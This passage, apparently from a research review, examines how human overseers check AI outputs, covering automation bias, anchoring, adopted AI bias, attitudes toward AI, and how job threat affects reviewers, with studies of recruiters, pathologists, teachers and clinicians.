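The recruiters with the bad AI clearly spent more time on each application, though they did not click on significantly more information. The evidence that this made them more accurate is much weaker. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision, the bad AI group did better, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

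In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with high-quality AI were slightly more accurate than those with no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Retellings have overstated the results. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a summary from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* in which recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or no AI.

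Recruiters with the good AI were right 74% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They may have been paying too little attention, but they also overrode the AI too often, rejecting about 26 of every 100 recommendations when only about 15 were wrong. At least 11 of those overrides must therefore have been mistaken. Recruiters with the bad AI overrode even more correct recommendations, at least 22 in every 100, and ended up about as accurate as their AI.

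Recruiters with a lot of experience in human resources got most of the benefit from the bad AI, which raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points. With the near-perfect AI, they gained 11 points and less experienced recruiters gained 17, because the experienced ones were more inclined to rely on their own judgment. An employer therefore needs to know how good the software is before deciding whether experienced or less experienced recruiters should check it.

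Studies often find that people working with a good AI do worse than the AI would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining them led to losses on decision-making tasks but showed more promise for creating content.

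The experiments in the meta-analysis used AI systems that are now several years old. If the pattern still holds, improvements in AI have probably increased the number of tasks where adding a person lowers average accuracy. Oversight could still be worthwhile, since a few serious errors can matter more than average accuracy, but employers could not assume that adding a human reviewer helps.

### Anchoring and time pressure

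An AI's output can also influence an overseer who doesn't accept it outright. This can happen through anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first information one receives. A worker who would have estimated 20% might say 35% after seeing an AI's estimate of 50%, and feel that they had corrected the AI.

*Stuck on Suggestions* studied how 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, responded to AI advice. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a task on which experts often disagree. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half the images.

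On average, the experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI. Without time pressure, they were off by 13.6 percentage points when the experts worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. With time pressure, they were off by 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI.

The researchers then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, experts moved from their original side of the threshold to the AI's. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38. The study's "7% automation bias rate" is those 38 cases as a share of the 560 estimates.

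The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so it does not mean that experts accepted 7% of the AI's errors. Like the measures by Schemmer and colleagues, it leaves out errors that the expert and the AI shared. The experts never made a second set of estimates without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two attempts at a hard task. Earlier medical research found rates of 6% to 11% by the same kind of measure, according to the study.

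To measure anchoring, the researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's original estimate and the AI's. The original estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. Giving the AI nearly half the weight isn't necessarily a mistake, because averaging two estimates is sensible when they are independent and about equally good. But experts should have given the AI much less weight when it was wrong. Although they did give bad advice less weight, it still pulled their final estimates toward the AI's.

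Time pressure increased the weight experts gave the AI's advice from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts abandoned correct answers equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times each. When they did, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though this difference is uncertain because there were only 19 cases in each group.

Other studies have found both more and less reliance on automation under time pressure. A ten-second countdown also differs from a long queue of cases, because someone with a queue can choose which cases to hurry through, and will probably choose those where the AI's answer looks plausible. An employer would have to test checking under a heavy workload to learn how the workload affects it.

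The difficulty of checking an output matters even when workers have plenty of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that researchers first linked automation bias to people doing several tasks at once, like Skitka's students, but later found it in people with only one task. This may be because some outputs are hard to verify. Checking a quoted date against a document takes seconds, but counting the cells in an image takes much longer, so a worker who trusts both outputs equally would probably check the date and accept the cell count.

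The more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. The least and most experienced groups differed by about 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale similar to weight of advice. This difference was larger than the effect of the countdown, but the study could not show that experience caused it.

### Adopting an AI's bias

The pathologists could in principle have noticed each bad estimate by looking at the image, but a bias against a group is harder to spot one case at a time. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 hiring experiment, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave people recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured candidates of a particular race.

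The study found its 528 participants online rather than among recruiters. Each had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the CVs were matched for quality. Two of these belonged to white candidates, and the other two belonged to candidates who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified. Anyone who avoided that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got the extra place.

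Without AI, participants favoured white candidates about half the time for high-status jobs such as construction manager. With AI advice, their choices followed its preferences:

| AI's recommendations for high-status jobs | How often participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 75% |
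| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderate bias toward non-white candidates | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, participants reproduced it almost exactly. When it was total, they resisted slightly but still mostly followed the AI's suggestions. The direction of the bias made little difference, so participants weren't just using the AI as an excuse to follow existing stereotypes. Prior hiring experience did not noticeably reduce the AI's influence.

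The design made it easy to follow the AI because all four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could use its recommendation to break the tie without choosing a worse candidate. No single choice was clearly a failure to catch an AI error. The experiment therefore can't show that people would pass over a much stronger candidate because an AI recommended someone else. But close calls are common in hiring, and a small influence on each one can add up to discrimination.

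Some participants were also inattentive, choosing the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 scenarios (15%) even though the AI never recommended that person. The researchers excluded these scenarios, so the results describe people who were paying at least some attention.

A low opinion of the AI's recommendations did not fully protect participants from being swayed by them. Those who called the recommendations low quality still shifted a long way toward non-white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Wilson and colleagues asked for these opinions after the task, so some participants may have come to doubt the AI only after following it. Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing tended to pick about 13% more candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons between groups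 was statistically significant.

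## General attitudes toward AI and the detection of errors

Wilson and colleagues asked participants for their opinion of the AI only after the task. Beck and colleagues asked about attitudes to AI before their experiment on checking AI-extracted data. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published their study in April 2026.

### Sceptics and supporters checking the same figures

The researchers first surveyed 3,187 people in the United States about AI and automation, using six questions answered on a seven-point scale. A week later, they invited all the respondents to do what looked like an unrelated job. Only 1,230 did it, so they recruited others who had not taken the survey, bringing the total to 2,784 participants.

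Participants checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions, marking each one as correct or incorrect. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, such as the company's indirect emissions in 2020. The researchers themselves wrote these figures by hand and modelled the errors on ones that language models had made in earlier work. Everyone saw the same ten tables, and the last seven counted toward the results. Four of those seven came with a wrong figure.

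Participants with a negative view of AI marked more figures as incorrect than those with a favourable view. They missed fewer errors but wrongly overrode the AI more often, and they got more answers right overall. Beck and colleagues report that attitude predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did.

The experiment also offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this had no meaningful effect. The AI's first three figures were all wrong for some participants and all right for the others, which made no difference either. This does not necessarily conflict with the research on algorithm aversion, because Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true result after each forecast, while these participants had to notice the early errors for themselves.

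Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. They made fewer corrections and missed more errors than the others. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors, and suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them. But participants who had to supply the right figure also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% with the requirement and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics). Perhaps some people looked for the right figure and found that the AI had already given it. If so, an employer whose software is usually right might want to keep the extra step.

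Detection rates varied greatly by type of error. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the reporting rules, even though the rules were on every screen. In one table, 79% of participants rejected a correct figure from the AI. Recognising that it was correct took some knowledge of emissions accounting, so scepticism would not have helped.

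### Whether sceptics are better overseers

In a study by Beck and colleagues, sceptics of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, which is what a lower threshold for rejecting figures would produce. The result therefore doesn't show that sceptics were better at telling right figures from wrong ones, though Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics detect errors more reliably.

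The mix of cases also favoured participants who were ready to override the software. Four of the seven scored tables contained errors, so a participant who rejected every figure without checking would have scored 57%, while one who accepted every figure would have scored 43%. Employers are unlikely to keep software that is wrong more than half the time, and readiness to override is less useful when errors are rare.

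The researchers measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so the sceptics may have differed from the others in some other way that made them better at the task. The link remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but the sceptics could still have been more careful readers, for instance. The attitude data cover fewer than half of the participants. Those who had not taken the survey performed much like the people who favoured AI, and may have favoured it too.

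*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports how often people followed correct and wrong predictions. The researchers showed 295 participants 80 faces, half real and half computer-generated, each with a prediction about whether it was real. Some participants believed the predictions came from an AI and others believed they came from people, but the researchers had made them up, and half were wrong. Participants followed 76% of the correct predictions and 43% of the wrong ones. The supposed source made no significant difference to how often they followed the predictions or how accurate they were.

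Pearson and colleagues calculated d′ from how often people followed correct and incorrect predictions, so it measures how well they distinguished good guidance from bad, as an overseer must. The paper instead describes it as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones. People with fewer misgivings about AI had a lower d′. Among those who received AI guidance, d′ was 0.19 lower for each one-point step toward a more favourable view on a five-point scale, compared with an average d′ of 0.87. In this task, a difference of 0.19 is about three percentage points of accuracy.

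Attitudes to AI had no significant effect on the threshold, c, so people with a favourable view don't seem to have followed more predictions overall. They were, however, worse at choosing which ones to follow. The questionnaire scored positive and negative statements about AI separately. People who disagreed with the negative statements, such as that AI is sinister, had a lower d′, while agreement with the positive statements did not significantly predict d′.

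This would be strong evidence in favour of sceptics if participants had answered the questionnaire before the task rather than after it. Someone who was good at spotting wrong predictions would have noticed that the AI was often wrong and could have come away with a lower opinion of AI, which would produce the same correlation. This would also explain why the correlation was significant among people who received AI guidance but not among those who received human guidance. Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about attitudes before the task, but they didn't separate sensitivity from threshold, as Pearson and colleagues did.

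Scepticism also hurts performance when the AI is good. Pearson and colleagues cite a face-matching study in which people who thought well of an automated system improved more with its help. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) describe their earlier finding that people working with simulated facial recognition software were less accurate than the software alone, partly because they overturned its correct decisions.

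### Teachers reviewing a wrong grade

People can also be sceptical of AI and still let its mistakes through. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise in their own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others, which had only one and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, and asked what grade they would give.

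The table shows how far the teachers' own grades were from the fair grade, on average.

| | Grade from a "colleague" | Grade from an "AI" | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (not significant) |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers left a larger gap if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. The gap was 0.30 points larger after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. That is 22% of the gap for a colleague's grade, which is the study's headline figure. The simple averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

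For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with a gap anywhere from 0.63 points smaller to 0.41 points larger under the AI label, so they don't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. An analysis of both groups together provides better evidence that direction matters, because the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

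In every group, the average teacher's final grade was between 1.4 and 1.9 points from the fair grade, even though the list made that grade easy to work out. This error is much larger than the effect of the AI label, so most of it would have remained if the teachers had treated the AI exactly like a colleague. It is hard to tell how much of it came from anchoring on the suggested grade of 5, because every group saw a suggestion. Some teachers may also have had different standards.

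Nearly half of the teachers used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, but they were somewhat reluctant to let it grade. On a scale from −5 to 5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0, and their average rating of its ethical acceptability was −1.3. They were neutral on whether AI could grade fairly. About three in four of the teachers who expressed reservations in written comments raised moral concerns, such as whether an AI would take account of a student's illness or difficult home life.

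These objections may explain why the teachers' scepticism did so little to help them detect errors. A teacher can believe that AI does not understand students' lives and still expect it to add up marks correctly. The exercise included no information about the student's circumstances, so a teacher with this concern had no particular reason to distrust the grade.

The contrast between what the teachers said and did is also between averages, so the teachers who distrusted AI grading may not be the ones who accepted the harsh grade. Those who accepted it could have been the teachers who liked AI best, which would fit the results of Beck and colleagues.

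The subgroup results seem to support this. When grades were harsh, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological skills highly. It had no clear effect on older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, or those who rated their skills lower. However, being confident with technology does not necessarily mean viewing AI favourably or knowing how it fails. Goulas and colleagues also advise caution because the estimates for some groups overlap.

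Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is less cautious and describes the younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. But the study compared each group's response to the AI with its response to a colleague. A group could show a large difference because it was unusually good at correcting colleagues, rather than unusually bad at correcting the AI.

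After grading, the teachers rated the colleague or the AI on ability, responsibility and three other qualities. Goulas and colleagues calculated that perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades. They interpret this to mean that teachers let the AI's grade stand because they saw the AI as more competent.

This is hard to reconcile with the ratings. On average, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague for both harsh and lenient grades, although the difference was smaller for harsh ones. The calculation multiplies the label's effect on perceived ability by the relationship between perceived ability and the remaining gap. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the result can be positive only if teachers who thought the grader more able ended up closer to the fair grade, whereas deferring to a machine they thought competent would have left them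 further from it.

The grades may also have influenced the ratings, because the researchers asked for the ratings after the grading to keep the questions from influencing the grades. A teacher who had just left a 5 almost unchanged had a reason to call the grader competent. Goulas and colleagues describe this part of their results as suggestive. The main finding doesn't depend on it, because they assigned the labels at random, but the reason for the effect remains unclear.

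### When stated attitudes predict behaviour

Other studies also found that people's opinions of an adviser can be poor predictors of how much it influences them. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), volunteers said they distrusted human identification of faces more than computer identification. But being told that two faces were "same" or "different" changed their certainty equally, whether the label came from a human or a computer. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found that people's preference for one kind of advice did not predict whether or how they used it.

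People aren't very accurate about how much they rely on AI either. In the experiment by Pearson and colleagues, participants who said they had always used the predictions followed about 50 out of 80 on average. Those who said they had read the predictions but not used them followed an average of 43.5. Since half the predictions were wrong, someone who ignored them would have matched about 40, so the predictions probably swayed these participants a little without their realising it.

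People may accept an AI output even when they doubt it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. The clinicians reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the correct ones, but accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected about 16% of the correct ones, counting cases with no recorded answer as rejections.

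A threshold can explain this apparent inconsistency. Many of the wrong recommendations may have raised some doubt, but not enough for the clinician to reject them. After adjusting for other factors, trust in wrong recommendations was only about 0.8 points lower than trust in correct ones on a seven-point scale. The study was small, and most participants were nurses, who may be less used to making a diagnosis themselves. Participants also rated their trust on the same screen as their decision, so some may have adjusted the rating to match the decision.

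*EduPanel* (2026) found a similar gap among experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct outputs, so they could often tell the two apart. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). These similar rates don't necessarily show that the experts failed to act on the errors they noticed, because an expert whose own rating was sound should have kept it when the AI was wrong.

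Attitudes toward a particular system seem to predict reliance on it better than general attitudes toward AI do. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong in five of 24 cases. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to switch from a wrong answer when the system was right, but also more likely to give up a correct answer when it was wrong.

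Broader traits were less useful predictors. Dermatologists who enjoyed technology, felt in control of it or liked demanding mental work did not rely on the AI significantly more or less than others. A general readiness to trust technology did affect reliance, but only through trust in this system. That trust explained only 6% of the variation in reliance, and the dermatologists usually kept their first answer whatever the AI advised. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, general trust in AI at the start also did not clearly predict trust in the individual recommendations, although wanting to use AI in clinical practice did.

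People's attitudes toward AI may also affect whether they consult it more than they affect how carefully they check it. *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) asked 810 volunteers to judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, participants could choose to see a verdict from ChatGPT and then an explanation. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong. People who believed beforehand that chatbots are usually or always correct were more likely to look at the verdicts, but they did not differ significantly from other participants in how likely they were to open the explanations or how long they spent on them.

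Mei and colleagues mainly studied how people make decisions in general. Participants with a strong tendency to leave decisions to others, which psychologists call buckpassing, looked at the AI's verdict for 33% of statements, compared with 25% for those with a weak tendency. They also spent less time on the explanations they opened, while people who normally gather information carefully before deciding spent more. The differences in time were small, with one extra point on a 12-point scale changing the average of 14 seconds by about half a second. The link between buckpassing and looking at verdicts was only borderline significant after accounting for age, education and similar factors.

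Accuracy did not differ significantly between decision styles, so spending longer on the explanations did not noticeably improve people's answers. Looking at the AI's verdict may have mattered more. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 23% of the time if they had looked at its verdict and 57% if they hadn't. But people chose when to look, probably when they were unsure, so seeing the verdict may not have caused the whole difference.

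Much of the research on trust still relies on self-reports. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that 57 explicitly measured trust, 41 of them mainly through self-reports. Such studies can show whether staff are likely to welcome a system, but not whether they will catch its errors.

An employer who chooses overseers by their attitudes faces the same problem. Sceptics would probably override the AI more often, which is useful only if the AI is wrong often enough. Beck and colleagues suggest measuring reviewers' attitudes in advance, where possible, and choosing people with a range of views. That makes sense when several people review each output. When only one person does, a job candidate's chance of having a wrong score corrected would depend partly on which reviewer got the file. Employers could avoid relying on reviewers' attitudes by testing them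 with planted errors, as Peh and colleagues do.

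## Job threat and professional standing

Job threat is the belief that AI may take over one's job or reduce its pay, status or skill. A worker can fear an AI system for the same reason they think highly of it. For example, a recruiter who sees scoring software improve may trust it more and also worry more about keeping their job. A questionnaire about favour or scepticism toward AI can easily miss this worry.

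Workers who oversee AI have more reason than most to fear that it will replace them. They watch software do work that they or their colleagues used to do, and if it stopped making mistakes, their employer would no longer need anyone to check it. But workers who resist AI cite doubts about its performance more often than fear of replacement. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of which tasks US workers want AI agents to take over, 45% of those who resisted automation doubted the AI's accuracy, capability or reliability, while 23% feared for their jobs.

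### What a threatened worker might do

Suppose a recruiter who reviews candidate scores hears that the company may halve the recruitment team. The news could plausibly affect the reviews in at least five ways, not all in the same direction.

A recruiter who sees the software as a rival might check its work more closely, because each mistake they find is an argument for keeping a human. If the extra checking is competent, the recruiter would miss fewer errors and wrongly override the software less often.

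Workers may also override AI to prove their worth. A recruiter who accepts every score looks dispensable, so they may change a few. Sterz and colleagues similarly describe overseers who overwrite outputs to feel needed. Almog (2025) found in *Barriers to AI Adoption* that workers followed AI recommendations less when an evaluator could see them doing so. Overrides made to prove one's worth would catch some errors by luck, but most would be wrong if the software is usually right.

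The recruiter might also discount the software to protect their self-esteem, because deciding that the scores are poor is more comfortable than accepting that a program does as well as someone with twenty years of experience. They would then override the scores more readily and make much the same mistakes as a recruiter who was showing off, but they would make them even when nobody was watching.

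Fear could instead make the recruiter compliant. If management has paid for the software and wants staff to use it, a recruiter who keeps disagreeing with it may expect to be among the first to be laid off. Accepting doubtful scores would then feel safer, but the recruiter would miss more errors.

Finally, the recruiter might disengage. Someone who expects to lose the job has less reason to care about doing it well, and clicking "approve" is usually the least tiring way to get through a queue of files.

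| Response to job threat | Missed errors | Wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Checking more closely | Fewer | Fewer |
| Overriding to prove one's worth | Fewer | More |
| Discounting the AI | Fewer | More |
| Complying with management's wishes | More | Fewer |
| Disengaging | More | Fewer, if accepting takes the least effort |

Only closer checking would make the recruiter better at telling wrong scores from right ones. Disengagement would make them worse at it, and the other responses mainly change how much doubt they need before overriding a score. If anxious recruiters override more often, the cause could therefore be either care or defensiveness.

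Fear may also affect workers differently. If it makes half a team more vigilant and the other half more compliant, the two effects could cancel out in the team's average.

### AI as an opportunity or a threat

There is little causal evidence on how job threat and professional standing affect oversight. A good test would vary overseers' risk of losing their work to the AI, plant errors in its output, and count both the errors they miss and the correct outputs they override. No published experiment seems to have done this. In an economics experiment where firms could replace workers with robots, the threat of replacement did not change how hard the workers worked, but the experiment did not test how carefully they would check a machine's output.

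The closest evidence comes from *Opportunity Versus Threat Appraisals of AI Aids* (2026), a set of four experiments published in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*. The researchers led some participants to see a powerful AI aid as an opportunity for employees and others to see it as a threat. Participants gathered information and made a first decision alone, then saw a recommendation that contradicted it and made a final decision. The researchers made up the recommendations and presented them as coming from an AI, a technique known as the Wizard of Oz method.

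In the first experiment, employees estimated people's weights. Those who saw AI as an opportunity put less effort into their first decision than those who saw it as a threat, and they deferred to the AI more often when its estimate differed from theirs. The other three experiments found the same pattern among HR professionals and medical students doing realistic tasks from their own fields. The researchers attribute it to a stronger preference for using the AI over deciding alone.

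A comparison between opportunity and threat does not establish that a little fear keeps people alert, because it cannot show which of the two changed behaviour. Threat may have made people work harder, or the prospect of an opportunity may have made them relax.

Adding a control group, whose view of AI the researchers don't try to influence, can help show whether optimism makes people less vigilant or threat makes them more vigilant. Singer and SimanTov-Nachlieli included one in experiments with HR professionals and medical students, described in *Examining the Impact of Distinct AI Perceptions on Professionals’ Task Effort*, an abstract that appears to cover an earlier version of the same research. Participants who saw AI as an opportunity made less effort and complied more than either the threat group or the control group. The researchers describe this as a harmful effect of seeing AI as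 an opportunity, and report no such effect for seeing it as a threat. So optimism probably made participants less vigilant, and there is little sign that threat made them more vigilant.

They also surveyed employees who already worked with AI decision aids. Those who saw AI as more of an opportunity were more inclined to rely on it rather than on themselves, and this reliance was associated with "technological loafing", or putting in less effort when the AI could do the work. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments because the employees rated their own effort, and because people who like letting software do their work may see AI as an opportunity for that reason.

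In two of the four later experiments, the preference for using the AI was evident among participants with more experience in the field. Singer and SimanTov-Nachlieli likewise found a stronger effect among HR professionals who were confident in their abilities and medical students with more expertise. Experienced people usually rely less on automated advice, as the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* did, so an employer might count on them to resist a wrong recommendation. An enthusiastic launch could weaken oversight by making the people best able to judge the output less likely to resist it.

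The participants who saw AI as a threat did not necessarily make better decisions. The researchers measured effort and compliance, and resisting an AI's advice improves a decision only when the advice is wrong.

The drop in effort is a clearer warning, since someone who has gathered less information is less able to recognize a wrong recommendation. But participants made this effort before they saw the AI's advice, and many overseers don't form their own opinion before seeing such advice. For a recruiter who sees the score as soon as they open a file, the result only suggests that optimism might also reduce checking.

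The threat in these simulations was also mild, because nobody's actual job depended on the AI. A passing thought that AI threatens employees may have little effect on someone's work, while months of rumours about redundancies could produce any of the responses in the table. An employer who wants careful overseers should therefore be cautious about promising that AI will make their work easy, but has no good reason to frighten workers.

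### Losing standing among colleagues

People can feel threatened by AI even if their jobs are safe. In *More to Lose*, SimanTov-Nachlieli (2024) focuses on concern about standing relative to colleagues and deliberately leaves aside fear of replacement. If a tool helps weak performers more than strong ones, the strong ones may lose their lead even though their own work improves.

In the first of five studies, 209 business students guessed people's weights from photographs. The researchers then randomly told them that their performance was high or average compared with other participants, and said that a highly capable AI might join the next round. Among those who believed they ranked high, 24% did not want the AI, compared with 11% of those who believed they were average. Some of the high-ranked students who refused said they were good enough without it. Others objected that it would help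 their competitors. One wrote, "I don't want the bad ones to be good."

A second study, of 810 US employees, tested the effects of performance and rank separately. The researchers told participants that they had got either 80% or 60% of the guesses right, and that this was either high or average among their peers. The AI was right 90.5% of the time, so everyone stood to gain from it. Participants told they ranked high recommended the AI less strongly than those told they were average, by 0.6 points on a nine-point scale. The gap between those told 80% and those told 60% was half as large.

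These experiments also partly test the idea that people discount AI to protect their self-esteem. In the third study, being ranked high raised participants' confidence in their own estimates by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. It barely changed their confidence in the AI, yet they supported the AI less. If the same is true of recruiters, an employer who tried to win over its best ones by showing them how accurate the software is would not be addressing their objection to it.

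Telling employees that rankings would stay the same worked better. In the fifth study, 892 employees imagined being programmers at a company considering an AI tool. When they read that everyone elsewhere had benefited equally, so nobody's rank should change, the effect of a high rank reversed. This is stronger evidence than the participants' own explanations because the researchers directly varied how stable the rankings were.

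SimanTov-Nachlieli measured support for introducing an AI, not how people treated its output afterwards. Average support was above the midpoint of the scale in every group. An employer that picks its most successful recruiters to check the software may be picking those with the most standing to lose, but the experiments do not show that such people override more correct scores.

### Physicians' professional identity

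Professionals may also feel that AI threatens how they understand their work. Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl surveyed 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians between 2017 and 2019 for *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Participants read about "Sherlock", a fictional system, modelled on IBM's Watson, that recommends treatments and agrees with leading cancer specialists 90% of the time.

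The researchers distinguished threats to professional recognition, such as losing expert status, from threats to professional capabilities, such as losing control over decisions about patients. Both were associated with more resistance to Sherlock, but when the researchers analyzed them together, only the threat to capabilities still predicted resistance directly. Physicians who resist an AI may therefore care more about keeping control over decisions than about prestige. If so, giving them the authority to override the AI could reduce the threat they feel as well as protect patients.

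The survey also measured self-threat, the feeling that using Sherlock would make one less competent or less worthy. In the paper's results, people who felt more self-threat resisted more, with a correlation of 0.49, although the abstract describes the link as negative.

These correlations are hard to interpret because the questions overlap. One of the threat statements is about physicians having "less control over patient medical decisions", and one of the resistance statements is about not wanting Sherlock to change how the respondent makes clinical decisions. Someone could agree with both because of a single opinion about who should decide.

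Students reported more threat and more resistance than experienced physicians. *Health Care Professionals’ Concerns About Medical AI and Psychological Barriers*, a review of research on medical staff, describes a similar difference in a Swiss survey of 170 people. Students were more likely than radiologists to see AI as a potential threat to diagnostic radiologists, while the radiologists worried about losing territory. Perhaps students feel more threatened because they have more of their careers ahead of them. They may also know less about the parts of the job that software can't do.

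The survey by Jussupow and colleagues cannot show whether physicians who feel threatened by AI make worse overseers, because no participant reviewed an AI recommendation. The researchers suggest two opposite dangers. Physicians might reject advice as soon as it contradicts them, and so wrongly override the AI more often. They might also retreat into the parts of the job that feel safe. Several participants planned to concentrate on soft skills and leave analysis to the AI, and a physician who does that will miss more of its errors.

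### Help that nobody asked for

The way an AI offers its output can be threatening in itself. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 working adults in the US to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and others read that ChatGPT or a colleague had offered it unprompted. In the unprompted ChatGPT version, a message popped up offering to work on ideas if they uploaded the data.

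Participants found unrequested help more threatening to their sense of competence and independence than help they had asked for. Those who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use it in future, and expected less from it. Even requested help was more threatening when it came from ChatGPT than from a colleague. Harari and Amir suggest that people are more comfortable accepting help from colleagues because they are used to exchanging favours with them, and that this does not carry over to software.

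A second experiment, with 571 people, compared an AI that offered help and waited for an answer with one that helped without asking. Participants found both more threatening than help they had requested, but the two did not differ significantly. Asking first may therefore do little to protect someone's pride.

Most overseers receive AI output without asking for it. On this account, receiving files with scores already attached suggests to the recruiter from the start that they need help. An employer could let recruiters request a score after reading the file. That might reduce the threat, and it would let recruiters form their own opinion first, though it would take longer. But Harari and Amir's participants only imagined the situation and had no actual advice to judge as right or wrong. Reluctance to accept help could lead overseers to override correct advice more often, or it could fade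 once the help proved useful.

Fast Company's *Your new most annoying coworker is a robot* describes an older experiment in which people competed with a robot at a task. When the robot performed very well, people were discouraged from working harder and spoke more disparagingly of their own work. As the robot improved, they liked it less but rated it as more competent. This looks more like disengagement than like discounting a rival to protect one's self-esteem. However, the robot did not give advice, so people had none to accept or override.

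### Anxiety, use and disengagement

Surveys show that employees who feel threatened by AI don't always avoid it. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 2,257 employees about four kinds of threat: changes to their work, loss of control, loss of skills and loss of status. Most of the researchers work at technology companies.

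Employees who thought AI added to their tasks and responsibilities used it more often and had used it for longer. Those who feared for their status tended to use it less, but this link was not consistently significant. The variety of skills a job required and the freedom it allowed were more consistent predictors of whether people used AI at all.

The link between changing work and heavier use is probably weak evidence about fear, because people who use AI every day are the most likely to notice that it has changed their jobs. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show which came first. Frequent use is also not the same as careful use. A worker may open an AI tool many times a day because the employer counts how often staff use it.

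The polling company Gallup has better evidence on anxiety because it surveyed some of the same US workers repeatedly between 2023 and early 2026. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis compared workers' answers when they thought technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years with their answers when they did not think so.

| When workers feared for their job | Difference from when they did not |
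|---|---|
| Engagement with work | 0.20 standard deviations lower |
| Job satisfaction | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| Burnout | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
| Actively looking for another job | 4.1 percentage points more likely |

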